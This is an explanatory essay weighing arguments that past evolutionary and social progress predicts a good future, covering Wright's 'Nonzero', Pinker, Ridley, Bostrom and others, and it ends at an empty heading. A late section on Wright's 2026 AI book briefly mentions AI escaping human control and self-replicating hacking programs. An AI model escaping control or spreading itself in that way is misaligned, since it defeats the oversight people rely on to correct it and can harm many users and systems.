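# Arguments from evolutionary progress to a good future, and what they imply for advanced technology

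## What is the argument from evolutionary progress?

The argument from evolutionary progress, or progress argument for short, infers a probably good future from a long record of improvement in living things and in human societies. Versions of it go back at least to the Enlightenment. The French philosopher Condorcet held in 1795 that, barring a general cataclysm, human improvement would last as long as the planet, as Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, recounts. Few writers state every premise, but a full version would run like this:

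1. Over the history of life and of human society, complexity and cooperation have grown.
2. Welfare and morality have improved along with them.
3. A lasting cause produced this improvement.
4. That cause will still operate under future technology.
5. So the future will probably be good.

Steps 1 and 3 are factual claims, though the causal claim in step 3 is much harder to test because history has happened only once. Step 2 mixes fact with value. A historian can establish from burial records that people live longer than they used to, but whether a longer life or the end of slavery counts as an improvement is a value judgement, even where nearly everyone agrees. Steps 4 and 5 are forecasts, and step 5 also includes a value judgement in the word "good".

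Even if complexity and cooperation have really grown, the rest of the argument can fail. An empire may become larger and better organised while its subjects go hungrier, which would make step 2 false. Step 4 has to rule out another kind of failure, in which the cause of the growth stops working. For example, a port may grow rich for a century because every steamship has to stop there for coal. Once ships burn oil, that history is a poor guide to the port's future, even though we can explain it well.

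Doubts about each step also add up. If each of the first four steps has a 90% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. The other 34% is the chance that this argument gives no support, though the future might still go well for reasons unrelated to evolution.

### Four senses of progress

"Progress" in this debate can mean greater complexity, more cooperation, higher welfare or moral improvement. Complexity is how many different parts a thing has and how much they depend on one another. A mammal is more complex than a bacterium, and London is more complex than a band of foragers. Cooperation means that several parties, such as cells in a liver or merchants in a trading league, act together for a result that each can share in. Welfare is how well a life goes for whoever lives it, including health, length of life, enjoyment and freedom from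 pain. Moral improvement is a change for the better in how people treat others, including any widening of the moral circle, which is the set of beings whose interests a society thinks matter.

These definitions do not guarantee that the four rise together. In the Atlantic slave trade, shipowners, insurers, planters and bankers on several continents cooperated closely in an intricate business. It was a catastrophe for the enslaved people they shipped, and few would now deny that it was a moral catastrophe too. Getting from step 1 to step 2 therefore requires evidence about welfare and about morals, and evidence of more elaborate organisation is no substitute.

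Biology has a similar gap between being more complex and being better. Berry, reviewing the journalist Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* for the London Review of Books, points out that complexity has drawbacks. Complex bodies take a long time to build, so complex organisms have long generations, while bacteria can reproduce in minutes. Complex organisms also don't always win against simpler ones, as the example of HIV, one of the simplest biological entities, shows. Berry concludes that what counts as progress depends on the observer. That seems right as a reply to anyone who infers that organisms are better just because they are more complex. It doesn't answer someone who argues separately that complex creatures matter more because they have minds, but that is a claim about value and needs its own defence.

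### Natural selection and cultural evolution

Explanations of the record rely mainly on two processes. One is natural selection, which requires that organisms differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that organisms with certain traits leave more offspring than the rest. Over many generations those traits become common. The only improvement this guarantees is a better fit to present conditions, which can involve losing organs. Fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, and tapeworms have no gut. The biologist T. H. Huxley wrote in 1888, in a passage that Hughes quotes, that evolution can modify an organism upward or downward, depending on the conditions.

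Darwin was less guarded in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). As Hughes also records, he reasoned that no cataclysm had ever broken the line of descent leading to present species, so we might expect "a secure future of equally inappreciable length". He added that natural selection would tend to move bodily and mental faculties towards perfection. These two claims make up most of the progress argument. One problem is that any creature able to think about its ancestors has an unbroken line of them, however poor their odds of survival once were.

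Cultural evolution is change in ideas, techniques and institutions through variation, copying and unequal spread. It can run much faster than natural selection because nobody has to wait for a new generation. People copy from strangers as well as from parents, and they often create new variants on purpose. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin called this a second kind of heredity, one of example and education. He contrasted a young otter, which knows at once what to do when put into water, with a baboon born in captivity, which blunders when set free because it has had no one to learn from. Human beings depend on this second heredity more than any other species does, and schools, libraries and laws can store far more than chromosomes can.

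Cultural evolution probably favours welfare somewhat, since people tend to copy what they expect to be useful to them. But people also copy things for bad reasons, and harmful practices can spread widely, as smoking did around the world in a few centuries. Conquerors have also imposed many institutions on people who would never have chosen them.

### Shared gains and shared losses

Modern versions of the argument often borrow from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a zero-sum situation, such as a tennis match, one side's gain equals the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum situation, gains and losses need not cancel, so all the parties can gain or all can lose.

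Suppose two hunters each get 2 units of meat by hunting alone. If they hunt together, they can bring down a larger animal and get 5 each. But one can cheat by letting his partner do the dangerous work and then running off with the meat. The cheat then gets 6 and the partner gets 0.

| | B does his share | B looks after himself |
|---|---|---|
| **A does his share** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
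| **A looks after himself** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The hunters' total varies from 4 to 10, so the situation is non-zero-sum, and both would rather have 5 than 2. If B does his share, A gets 5 by doing the same and 6 by cheating. If B looks after himself, A gets 0 by doing his share and 2 by hunting alone. A does better by looking after himself in either case, and B is in the same position, so both end up with 2, even if they understand that they would each get 5 by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

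The incentives have to change, and repetition can change them. Suppose that after each hunt there is a probability *p* of another, and that a hunter whose partner has cheated him never joins that partner again. Steady cooperation then yields an expected total of 5/(1 − *p*), while cheating at once yields 6 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is 1/4 or more. Two neighbours who are likely to hunt together again can therefore keep a partnership going, while two strangers passing through could not. Punishment also works, because if the rest of the band takes 3 units from any cheat, he keeps only 3 of his 6, less than the 5 he would have got by cooperating.

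All of this depends on the payoffs, and technology can change them. If A gets a weapon that brings him 7 units when he hunts alone, he has no reason to join a hunt that brings him 5, however long he and B have worked together. Likewise, a cheat who can disappear after one theft has no reason to fear losing a partner.

Non-zero-sum interactions can also turn out badly for both sides. When both hunters look after themselves, each is 3 units worse off than he could have been. Nuclear war is worse, since both sides can lose nearly everything. If people's fortunes become more closely linked over time, they have more to gain or lose together, and the linkage alone doesn't determine which will happen.

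### Macaulay, Spencer and Teilhard de Chardin

The most quotable version of the inference comes from the British historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay. The poet Robert Southey had claimed that ordinary English people were better off in the early sixteenth century than in the nineteenth, and that the country was heading for ruin. In his 1830 reply, *Southey*, which Liberty Fund republishes, Macaulay asked on what principle people who see "nothing but improvement behind us" should expect only deterioration ahead. His main evidence was death records, which showed that English people had been living longer over several generations. He also listed statesmen since 1640 who had declared each new tax or debt ruinous and been wrong every time. He attributed progress to a "natural tendency of society to improvement" that worked through the industry of individuals. But he admitted that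 he could not prove that society had not reached a turning point, and he allowed exceptions for violent calamities such as those that ruined the Roman empire and, in the sixteenth century, Italy. His evidence came mostly from one country over about three hundred years. His question is a fair reply to someone who predicts decline without a reason, but the lack of such a reason is not itself grounds for expecting improvement.

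The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in his 1857 essay *Progress*, turned the tendency into a law of nature. He defined progress as the passage from uniformity to variety, rather than as change that makes people happier. An egg becomes an animal, and a tribe in which every man makes his own weapons becomes one with a specialist weapon-maker. He thought this happened because every change produces several further changes. Yet he concluded that progress is "not a thing within human control, but a beneficent necessity", which brings back the happiness he had left out of his definition. He mentioned cheaper goods and easier travel, but gave no general argument that variety benefits anyone. (He also ranked Europeans above other peoples by the supposed heterogeneity of their bodies, which shows how easily prejudice can pass for measurement here.) Teilhard de Chardin, in his wartime essay *Some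 Reflections on Progress*, measured progress by the growth of consciousness, which he traced through the increasingly elaborate nervous systems of fossil and living animals. Life had flourished against the odds for 300 million years, by his figure (current estimates exceed 3 billion), and he suggested that its advance might be inexorable. But he wrote that progress would not continue "of its own accord", so in his version, unlike Spencer's, the outcome depends on what people choose. They would have to unite, and do so freely, because unity by force would bring no growth of consciousness.

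### The present debate and the "Panglossian view"

Robert Wright, an American journalist, argues in *Nonzero* (1999) that evolution increases complexity and that complexity favours cooperative strategies (as summarised in Scialabba 2026). Matt Ridley, a British science writer, attributes progress to exchange and specialisation, which let people combine their ideas. Peter Corning, an American researcher on complex systems, explains the growth of complexity through synergy, his term for effects that parts can produce only together. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, is the main critic of inferring a good future from past progress.

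Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, also named the optimistic position the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists through one disaster after another that all is for the best. He defines it as the belief that evolution's past success gives us good grounds to expect it to keep leading in desirable directions, whether the evolution is biological, cultural or technological. Bostrom accepts that there has been a broad trend towards more complexity, knowledge, consciousness and coordinated organisation, and is willing to call it progress. One of his objections is that much of this progress may have been luck, which challenges step 3. His other objection challenges step 4. Even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, the good trend might not continue, and complexity could keep increasing while everything people value disappears. Bostrom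 does not predict that outcome, and he thinks the evidence supports agnosticism, not pessimism.

The label fits Spencer's closing words and Darwin's sentences about a secure future better than it fits Wright or Corning. In *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Wright said that "very good things can happen, if you do the right thing", and by the right thing he meant global coordination instead of an arms race. Corning (2025) also made a good outcome depend on deliberate choices. Both in effect make step 4 conditional on such choices, so to estimate the probability of step 5 we need to know how likely people are to make them, in addition to what the record shows.

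## Why does Robert Wright think cooperation tends to grow?

Wright finds the lasting cause that the progress argument needs in a sequence that keeps repeating. He set it out in *Nonzero* and summarised it in an essay for the website Metanexus, also titled *Nonzero*. With the role of rivals spelled out, it runs like this:

1. A new technique of communication, transport or production makes a shared gain possible.
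2. Some groups capture the gain by solving two problems. They pass on the information that joint work requires, and they stop people from taking the benefits without contributing.
3. Those groups outcompete others, which copy them, join them or lose ground.
4. People now depend on more people than before, and the next technique starts from this larger base.

Wright argues that, over the long run, non-zero-sum situations have produced more mutual benefit than exploitation. He accepts that powerful and treacherous people often exploit the weak, and that everyone can end up worse off.

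### From foraging families to chiefdoms

One of Wright's examples in *Nonzero* is the rise of chiefs. In *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of the book, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recounts Wright's contrast between two Native American societies that lived by hunting and gathering. The Shoshone had hardly any organisation above the family, while the peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast had something close to a government. The coast was a much richer environment, which may explain a lot of the difference. But Wright argues that people would not have stayed in simple bands forever, because they compete and innovate even when their surroundings don't change.

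Suppose thirty families live along a salmon river, and each can catch 100 fish a season alone. A weir, which is a fence that steers fish into traps, would bring in 6,000 fish a season if everyone helped to build it. That is 200 fish per family, twice what each could catch without the new technique.

A family that skips the building work but still turns up for the fish does even better, so someone has to call people to work and refuse fish to those who stay away. A chief can do both. If he keeps 600 fish, each family gets 180. He needn't be public-spirited, because, as Wright remarks, leaders who neglect the public welfare can damage their own. In the example, if the chief took more than 3,000 fish, each family would get fewer than 100 and would do better to leave him. The economist Pierre Lemieux picks out Wright's remark in an otherwise hostile review for the Independent Institute, a libertarian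 think tank.

A village that gets 180 fish per family can feed more children and more fighters than the village upstream that gets 100. The upstream families can build their own weir, accept the same chief, or risk losing their stretch of river. If they join, one chief settles quarrels across both villages, and trade between them is less risky. Together, the villages can take on bigger projects and can also fight a war with the next chiefdom along the coast.

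The shared gain explains why people build the weir, but the theory doesn't explain how they divide the fish. The families are no worse off than they were alone if the chief takes anything from zero to 3,000 fish. Once he has fighters who can stop families from leaving, he can take more than 3,000. Fukuyama points out that most games have several stable outcomes, and that players may end up in a poor one for arbitrary reasons. A dictatorship and a constitutional democracy can both supply public goods such as roads and defence, but life under them is very different. Societies can also get stuck in poor outcomes. Economists have argued that China spent most of a thousand years in a trap that kept people close to subsistence. So even if Wright is right that cooperation grows, it remains an open question whether cooperation improves welfare.

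### Genes, cells and vampire bats

Wright applies the same argument to biology, where cooperation can arise without any party understanding its benefits. If an animal dies young, none of its genes pass to offspring, so natural selection favours genes whose effects combine to keep the body working. Wright compares these genes to the three Apollo 13 astronauts, who would either all get home or all die. In his account, when animals become more complex, more genes are involved in larger non-zero-sum games with one another.

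Biologists have identified several conditions under which this kind of cooperation can evolve, including kinship. The British biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* measures how closely the helper and the relative are related, *b* is the number of offspring the relative gains and *c* is the number the helper loses. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so the sibling has to gain more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. For the cells of one body *r* is close to 1, which helps explain why skin cells support the body while only eggs and sperm produce offspring.

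Unrelated parties need a reason other than kinship to cooperate. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They are not kin to the cells around them, but they can reproduce only if those cells survive. Vampire bats cooperate through repeated exchanges, as Wright (1999) described in an essay adapted from the book. A bat that comes home hungry may get blood from a friend, and it returns the favour when the friend is hungry.

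Competition often drives cooperation. Male bottlenose dolphins form teams to win access to females, and teams form alliances with other teams. Team X helps team Y beat team Z, and Y later helps X in return. Dolphins that are better at building coalitions probably leave more offspring, which raises the standard for the next generation. This is the third step in Wright's sequence, with mating success in place of territory. Wright also uses such contests to argue that intelligence was likely to evolve.

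Citizens are much more like the bats than like the cells of a body. They are almost unrelated, they can change jobs or countries, and their interests conflict every day. Lemieux cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's remark that individuals in a society, unlike cells, do not occupy fixed places for life. Kinship makes the cells of a body cooperate, but human societies have to rely on repeated dealings, reputation and punishment.

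### What Wright means by "almost inevitable"

Wright makes three claims of decreasing strength. The first is that natural selection, given enough time, was almost inevitably going to produce a species about as intelligent as ours. The second is that once human culture had gathered momentum, by about the Upper Palaeolithic (the last part of the Old Stone Age), social organisation was almost inevitably going to spread across the planet. The third is that these two trends are some evidence, though not proof, of a larger purpose. He summed up the first two claims by calling the growth of complexity "so probable as to border on the inevitable".

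Wright's claim is about the whole record, and it allows any particular society to fail. Suppose fifty separate societies each have a 5% chance per millennium of inventing farming. The chance that at least one invents it in a given millennium is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the others can then copy it or lose out to it. People did invent agriculture several times in widely separated places, which Fukuyama counts in Wright's favour. Because the claim is about the whole record, the fall of Rome doesn't trouble Wright. Berry complains in the London Review of Books that he treats such setbacks as minor wobbles. Wright's reason, which Lemieux reports approvingly, is that barbarian invasions broke up rigid empires and made room for new experiments.

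The calculation depends on having many separate societies, though. If each of fifty societies has a 10% chance of collapsing in a given century, and their fates are independent, the chance that all fifty collapse is 1 in 10⁵⁰. If they merge into a single society with the same risk, the chance of total collapse is 10%. The growing interdependence Wright describes therefore removes the protection that made his trend so dependable. Even if he is right about everything up to the present, the record of many regional societies provides little evidence of how safe a single worldwide one would be.

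### Pinker's letter

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted much of Wright's argument in a 2000 letter to him, published in Slate's *The Book Club*. He agreed that organisms and societies become more complex because parties that team up and specialise compete better, provided they can communicate and detect cheats. He also praised Wright for explaining the trend without mystical forces. But he rejected the suggestion that complex life and global cooperation are in some sense the goal or destiny of the process.

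Pinker argued that natural selection has only one "goal", replication, and that cooperation is one of many traits that serve it. Size, speed, parental care and weaponry have also increased, but nobody takes the increase in weaponry to show that lethal weapons are our destiny. Wright's own argument for purpose has the same problem. He imagines a long-lived alien who repeatedly removes the most complex species from the tree of life. New complex species eventually evolve each time, and Wright takes this persistence, guided by feedback through the genes, as a hallmark of purpose. But he adds that flight would also come back if she removed everything that flies. Any trait that is useful often enough would therefore pass his test, so passing it doesn't make complexity or cooperation special.

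The progress argument needs only a cause that keeps operating, not a cosmic purpose. Pinker's example of weapons is still a problem for it. Anyone who extends the long trend in cooperation into the future should also extend the trend in destructive power, which could end the growth in cooperation.

Pinker also thought that the resemblance Wright saw between organic and human history depended partly on which trend he chose to compare. People want things like comfort, friendship, knowledge and entertainment, which more complex societies often supply, but they don't seek social complexity for itself. Music, humour and dance have also improved over human history, with no similar trend in plants and animals. On this view, two different processes happen to share one trend. If so, Wright can't use billions of years of biology as extra evidence about the future of society. He has only some tens of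 thousands of years of cultural evolution, which may still be enough to show a direction but cover only one planet's history.

Pinker's last objection bears most directly on the future. He expected cooperation to level off at the point where its pleasures balance those of rivalry, such as having more than the neighbours or the "warm glow of ethnic chauvinism". This is plausible, because the first few trading partners usually bring more benefit than the hundredth. But new technology, the first step in Wright's sequence, can move that point. Container ships and cheap phone calls made it worth dealing with people on the other side of the world. A technology that makes conquest easier, or that lets one country do without the others, would move the point back. So Pinker's objection gives us no strong reason to think that cooperation has already peaked, though Wright's argument doesn't guarantee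 that the next technology will increase it.

### Was the hypothesis ever tested?

In *Chicken Soup for the Evolutionist's Soul*, the science writer Michael Shermer (2000) complained that Wright never tested his hypothesis. Shermer said Wright gave only examples that fit it, with no trend lines comparing zero-sum and non-zero-sum exchanges over time. He called this confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports a belief and overlooking the rest, and pointed to the wars and massacres of the 1990s in Bosnia, Chechnya and East Timor.

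The charge about method seems right to me, but the counterexamples are weaker than Shermer thought. Wright's claim was about the long-run balance, which three recent wars can't settle any more than three trade treaties could. He also never said that competition was fading, since rivalry between groups is part of his mechanism. But if both peace and war can count as evidence for his theory, he needs to say what would count against it.

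Parts of Wright's argument are testable. Historians can estimate how many people lived under the largest government at different dates, how far goods travelled and what share of their food people bought from strangers. If those measures had shown no trend over ten thousand years, Wright would be wrong. The ratio Shermer asked for is harder to measure, because most relationships mix shared and opposed interests. A merchant and a customer, for example, both gain from a sale but disagree about the price. Even perfect data on growing interdependence wouldn't establish whether shared gains, conquest or something else caused it.

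### War as a cause of cooperation

Fukuyama thinks that war caused much of the growth in cooperation. He reads *Nonzero* as modern support for Kant's idea of "asocial sociability", that people often cooperate because they need to compete with other groups, often by fighting them. Wright accepts much of this. The Greek city-states, for example, came to need one another when the Persians threatened them all.

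If war were the only force that could bind large groups, cooperation would have to stop short of the whole planet, because a united world has no foreign enemy. Wright has two replies. First, he distinguishes the push of a common enemy from the pull of a common gain, and says the pull produced much of the growth in interdependence over the last few thousand years. Two neighbours, for example, can water each other's plants without having a common enemy. Second, he argues that dangers such as environmental disaster and economic collapse can also push people to cooperate.

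His evidence for the second reply is an experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied boys at a summer camp without telling them. Sherif divided the boys into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups came to hate each other enough to riot, and they kept fighting after the contests ended. He then gave both groups problems that threatened everyone, such as a truck that broke down and a water supply that failed. Hostility fell, and some former enemies became lasting friends. The experiment shows that a threat need not be human to unite people. It is much weaker evidence about states, because the boys could see that the truck wouldn't start, and neither group could profit from leaving the water off. Governments dispute how serious a danger is, and they can gain by letting others pay to reduce it.

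Fukuyama draws a darker conclusion from the same theory. He thinks planetary government may come eventually, but perhaps only after nuclear war, environmental collapse and epidemics, and it could be a giant police state. He accepts that history has a direction over thousands of years, but doesn't think we can infer from this which form of global cooperation to support now.

### AI as a threshold in the history of life

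Wright returned to the theme a quarter of a century later in *The God Test* (2026), which treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a threshold in the planet's history on a scale of billions of years. His reasons, given in a podcast interview (Rozenshtein and Wright, *Scaling Laws*, 2026), are that AI is the first new kind of intelligence to rival the human kind, and that it arrives just as the growth of organisation, from cells to bodies to societies, has reached planetary size.

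He also thinks AI came about through a kind of evolution. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin training with no information about what words mean. A training program has the model predict the next word in a vast amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In the process, the model learns to represent each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which works like a position on a map.

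Wright illustrates this with a map of only two dimensions, lethality and speed. A rattlesnake sits at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, from the scorpion and √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, from the tiger, so on these two measures it is more like the scorpion. Real models use thousands of dimensions, and nobody specifies what the dimensions should stand for. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton demonstrated the principle in 1986 with a network of only ninety artificial neurons. He trained it on information from family trees, and it learned to separate nieces and sisters from nephews and brothers, although nobody had given it the concept of gender.

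Wright concludes that people have built "machines that invent machines that think", and that training compresses into months some of the engineering that took natural selection hundreds of thousands of years or more. The comparison is good as far as the products go. In both cases, repeated feedback produces working structures that no one designed. But the mechanisms differ. Natural selection sorts among the members of a population, whereas standard training takes one model and repeatedly applies a rule of the form

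θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for the model's internal numbers, *L* for its error and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so each step moves the other way. There is no family of competing models at this stage, and the changes aren't random.

Some bats share blood because sharing helped their ancestors leave descendants. A model trained on text has no such ancestors, so the biological half of *Nonzero* gives no separate reason to expect it to cooperate, though it may pick up cooperative habits from what people have written.

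### What changed between the two books

*The God Test* keeps the main story of *Nonzero*, that evolution and technology have a direction and lead to interdependence on a planetary scale. Wright still wants international institutions to manage that interdependence. In *Nonzero* he defended an international inspectorate with the power to search private homes for biological weapons. This horrified Lemieux, who hoped that better information technology would let private cooperation replace the state.

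Wright's warning is not new. In *Multiplying NonZero*, a Metanexus reviewer wrote that Wright did not equate growing complexity with progress and saw a turning point from which life could become remarkably better or remarkably worse. Wright's own summary was that history showed signs of raising the ratio of good to bad, or "at the very least" gave humanity that option.

In the earlier book, large-scale cooperation was among humans, and Wright said that social structures evolve to capture shared gains for reasons rooted in human nature. He now expects something like a global brain in which AIs make up more and more of the neurons. This extends Teilhard de Chardin's idea of a thinking layer around the Earth, whose neurons were human. Wright thinks AI makes such a brain more necessary, because he sees no other realistic way to protect human interests. AI also makes the project more dangerous,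 because a hybrid brain could cause a planetary catastrophe, or keep the planet in good order but be very bad for people.

The most important difference is probably the role of rivalry. In *Nonzero*, competition between groups spreads the arrangements that work. In the new book, competition among AI companies, among the firms that buy from them and among nations drives the technology forward faster than anyone can adapt to it. Chiefdoms had generations to copy a neighbour's institutions, and a chiefdom that got things wrong mostly harmed itself and its neighbours. Wright now wants people to restrain a process he once described mainly as a source of progress.

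Wright therefore now puts less emphasis on what was nearly inevitable and more on what people choose. He still thinks it was predictable that humanity would reach this point, but he thinks the outcome depends on what people do next. If they fail, he writes, the consequences will be severe and possibly apocalyptic.

### The governance and the outlook that Wright asks for

Wright argues for international rules because some dangers cross borders. AI might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, or someone might release a hacking program that copies itself from one data centre to another. No country can protect itself from these dangers by regulating only its own companies. He also borrows an argument about the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. If two nuclear powers both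 believe that the winner of this race will dominate the world, the one slightly behind has a strong reason to attack first, even if that belief is false.

Wright wants slower development and agreements that let countries check on one another. He doubts that formal monitoring will be enough, so he also wants what he calls organic transparency, the knowledge that countries gain about each other through trade, travel and good relations. He prefers "global governance" to "world government" and wants power to stay as decentralised as the technology allows. He points out that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no competitors, a concern close to Fukuyama's old worry about a police state.

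He thinks none of this will happen without a change of outlook. He asks people to practise cognitive empathy, which means understanding how a situation looks to someone else without necessarily sharing their feelings or agreeing with them. Mindfulness meditation is one way to get better at it. As an exercise, he suggests imagining how events look from Mars. Many Americans fear that China would use superintelligence to impose its system of government, but a Martian might notice that the United States has attacked other countries far more often than China has since 1979.

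Alan Rozenshtein, his interviewer and a law professor on leave at the AI company Anthropic, replied that even the strongest critics of China would welcome cooperation if they could get it, but they doubt that any institution could make it safe. Whether empathy would help depends on what each side wants. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, restraint yields 4*q* and racing yields 2*q* + 1, so restraint is at least as good once *q* reaches 1/2. In that case, learning that its rival also prefers restraint could end the race. But if racing alone is worth 5, racing yields 4*q* + 1, which is always more than 4*q*. Understanding the rival better would not change that, so the two countries would need inspections and penalties that alter the payoffs.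 Wright's programme includes both remedies, but inspections and penalties are much harder to put in place.

In his review, Scialabba found the book sound on governance but a little preachy, not vivid enough about either doom or utopia, and of little help on what AI will do to people's inner lives. He called the case for international rules a "no-brainer", but said the same was true of nuclear disarmament sixty years ago and of controls on greenhouse gases thirty years ago. Rozenshtein, another reviewer, admired the book but pointed out that Wright spends more time on AI escaping control than on people misusing AI. Wright answered that people need more persuading about the first danger, and that he is surer of near-term disruption to jobs, relationships and security.

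In June 2026, Wright told Lichtenberg that he drew hope from renewed talks between the United States and China on AI safety, and from the Trump administration's decision to review powerful models, an idea it had earlier mocked. He also said that catastrophes such as the Second World War tend to be what makes people think ambitiously about international order, and that he hoped it wouldn't take one this time.

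## How do Matt Ridley and Peter Corning explain progress?

Matt Ridley and Peter Corning agree with Wright that living things can gain together what none could gain alone. Ridley thinks most of the gains come from people trading and copying one another without anyone directing them, and he worries about governments that interfere. But Corning thinks humanity now needs governments to cooperate on purpose, and soon.

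Ridley's *The Origins of Virtue* (1996) argued that trust and cooperation grow from the bottom up, with nobody in charge. *The Rational Optimist* (2010) used exchange to explain why people have become richer. This argument depends on the earlier one about trust, because a stranger with an axe to sell has to expect payment rather than robbery. *The Evolution of Everything* (2015) extended the idea of bottom-up order to most of the human world, which Ridley thinks people produced without designing it, much as they produced the English language. *Ridley*, an article from the Rational Optimist Society, a group he founded, treats all his books as arguing that the most useful order is unplanned.

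### Two toolmakers

In the conference talk *When ideas have sex*, Ridley (2010) used two Stone Age toolmakers, Adam and Oz, to explain the gain from exchange. Each needs one spear and one axe.

| | Time per spear | Time per axe | Working alone | With trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam** | 4 hours | 3 hours | 7 hours | 6 hours (makes two axes) |
| **Oz** | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours (makes two spears) |

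Oz is faster at both tools, so he seems to have no use for Adam. But in the time Oz takes to make an axe he could make two spears, while Adam gives up only three quarters of a spear. Adam is therefore the cheaper source of axes, even though he is slower at making them. If they swap one axe for one spear, each saves an hour. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Ridley takes it from David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain trade between countries. (It comes up again in debates about whether people could still sell their work beside an AI that was better at everything.)

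Both toolmakers gain if an axe trades for between three quarters of a spear and two spears, but not always equally. If Oz can bargain for a rate of 0.8 spears per axe, he saves 1.2 hours on each axe he gets and Adam saves 12 minutes. So comparative advantage, like Wright's theory, doesn't determine how the gain is divided.

Ridley adds that the gain grows with practice. As Adam gets better at making axes and Oz at making spears, they have more reason to trade, and so to specialise. They also come to depend on each other, because after twenty years of making only axes, Adam will be a poor spear-maker if Oz moves away.

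Ridley measures prosperity by the time people save in meeting their needs. By his figures, a British worker on the average wage had to work six hours in 1800 to pay for an hour of reading light, 15 minutes in 1880, eight seconds in 1950 and half a second in 2010. The working time needed fell by a factor of more than 40,000. Light is about the most favourable example he could have picked, though, since a barber still needs roughly as long to cut someone's hair as in 1800.

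### Ideas that meet

Saving time on making axes doesn't by itself explain how people came to invent things like the computer mouse. Ridley notes that *Homo erectus*, an early human species, made the same kind of hand axe for about a million years. A mouse is out of date after five years, and it combines several older inventions, including plastic, the transistor and the laser. He thinks the difference is that people began to exchange things, which let their ideas combine.

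Ridley compares the exchange of ideas to sex, which lets a descendant inherit useful mutations from two different animals. Without sex, the two animals' descendants compete, and one line replaces the other. Chimpanzees teach their young to crack nuts with stones, but troops don't exchange techniques, so each troop's culture changes little.

Contact could matter so much because it lets people combine more ideas. Ten ideas can form 45 different pairs, so two isolated valleys with ten different ideas each have 90 pairs between them. Once a path connects the valleys, there are 190, because people can now pair each idea from one valley with each idea from the other. Most of the new pairs will be useless, but people can drop those and keep the few that work.

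One result is that people can make things that no individual understands. Ridley borrows this point from Leonard Read's essay "I, Pencil", which describes how thousands of people contribute to a pencil that none of them could make alone. Similarly, the head of a company that makes computer mice knows how to run the company, but not how to drill for the oil that goes into the plastic. Ridley concludes that a society's success depends less on how clever its members are than on how well they communicate. He calls this network of people a collective brain.

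Ridley's evidence that exchange came first is archaeological. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, but at a site in the Caucasus they made their tools from local stone. Modern humans in the same valley, about 30,000 years ago, also used obsidian from far away. The obsidian could have arrived through migration rather than trade. Ridley replies that the Kalkadoon people of Australia quarried stone axes that spread over much of the continent because they traded them with their neighbours for things like stingray barbs. That example shows that trade can carry objects a long way, but not that it did so in the Caucasus. The date is uncertain too. In the 2010 talk, Ridley put the start of exchange between groups at about 100,000 years ago, but in *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines* (2015) he put it at around 300,000.

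Collins (2012), in *Matt Ridley's The Rational Optimist*, accepted that exchange and innovation matter as much as Ridley says. But he objected to the evolutionary framing, which he thought implied a kind of progress that evolution doesn't have. This objection seems fair, because exchange combines ideas the way sex combines genes, whether or not the results are good. Some results are harmful, as when German chemists looking for better insecticides in the 1930s discovered the first nerve agents. Recombination explains why inventions multiply, but to conclude that lives will improve, Ridley also has to assume that people mostly keep the good inventions.

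### What the Tasmanians lost

If exchange drives invention, then cutting people off from each other should slow invention or even reverse it. Ridley's example is Tasmania, which became an island when the sea rose about 10,000 years ago. He says the islanders gave up bone tools, fishing equipment and clothing because a population of about 4,000 was too small to maintain specialised skills.

A small population can lose skills even though parents teach their children, because it may have very few people expert enough to teach a difficult craft. Suppose one person in a thousand has that expertise, so that Tasmania has four experts in each generation. If each has a 20% chance of dying without a trained successor, the chance that all four do is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, per generation. Over 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, the chance of losing the craft at some point is about 47%, even if the number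 of experts always recovers to four after a near miss. A population ten times as large would have forty experts, and the chance that all forty die without successors is practically zero. People with neighbours can also relearn a lost craft from them.

Ridley compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. He says it is a similar island, but the strait separating it from the mainland is narrower, and its people kept trading across it and did not lose their technology. The comparison is helpful, but it involves only two islands, which differ in other ways. People may also drop a tool because they no longer want it. A family with plenty of seals to eat might stop bothering with fish. To tell whether the Tasmanians lost skills or changed their tastes, archaeologists would need to know whether they were worse off without what they gave up.

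The Tasmanian case also limits how confident Ridley can be about progress. An article in The Conversation announcing one of his lectures described the bottom-up evolution of technology as "inevitable, inexorable and potentially infinite", and said its speed depends on how well exchange connects people. But technology did not advance inexorably in Tasmania. Ridley could answer that he means humanity as a whole, and that progress continued on the mainland. A worldwide network is much less likely than a small island to run out of experts, but if it failed, it would have no neighbour to learn from.

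### Nobody runs London's lunch

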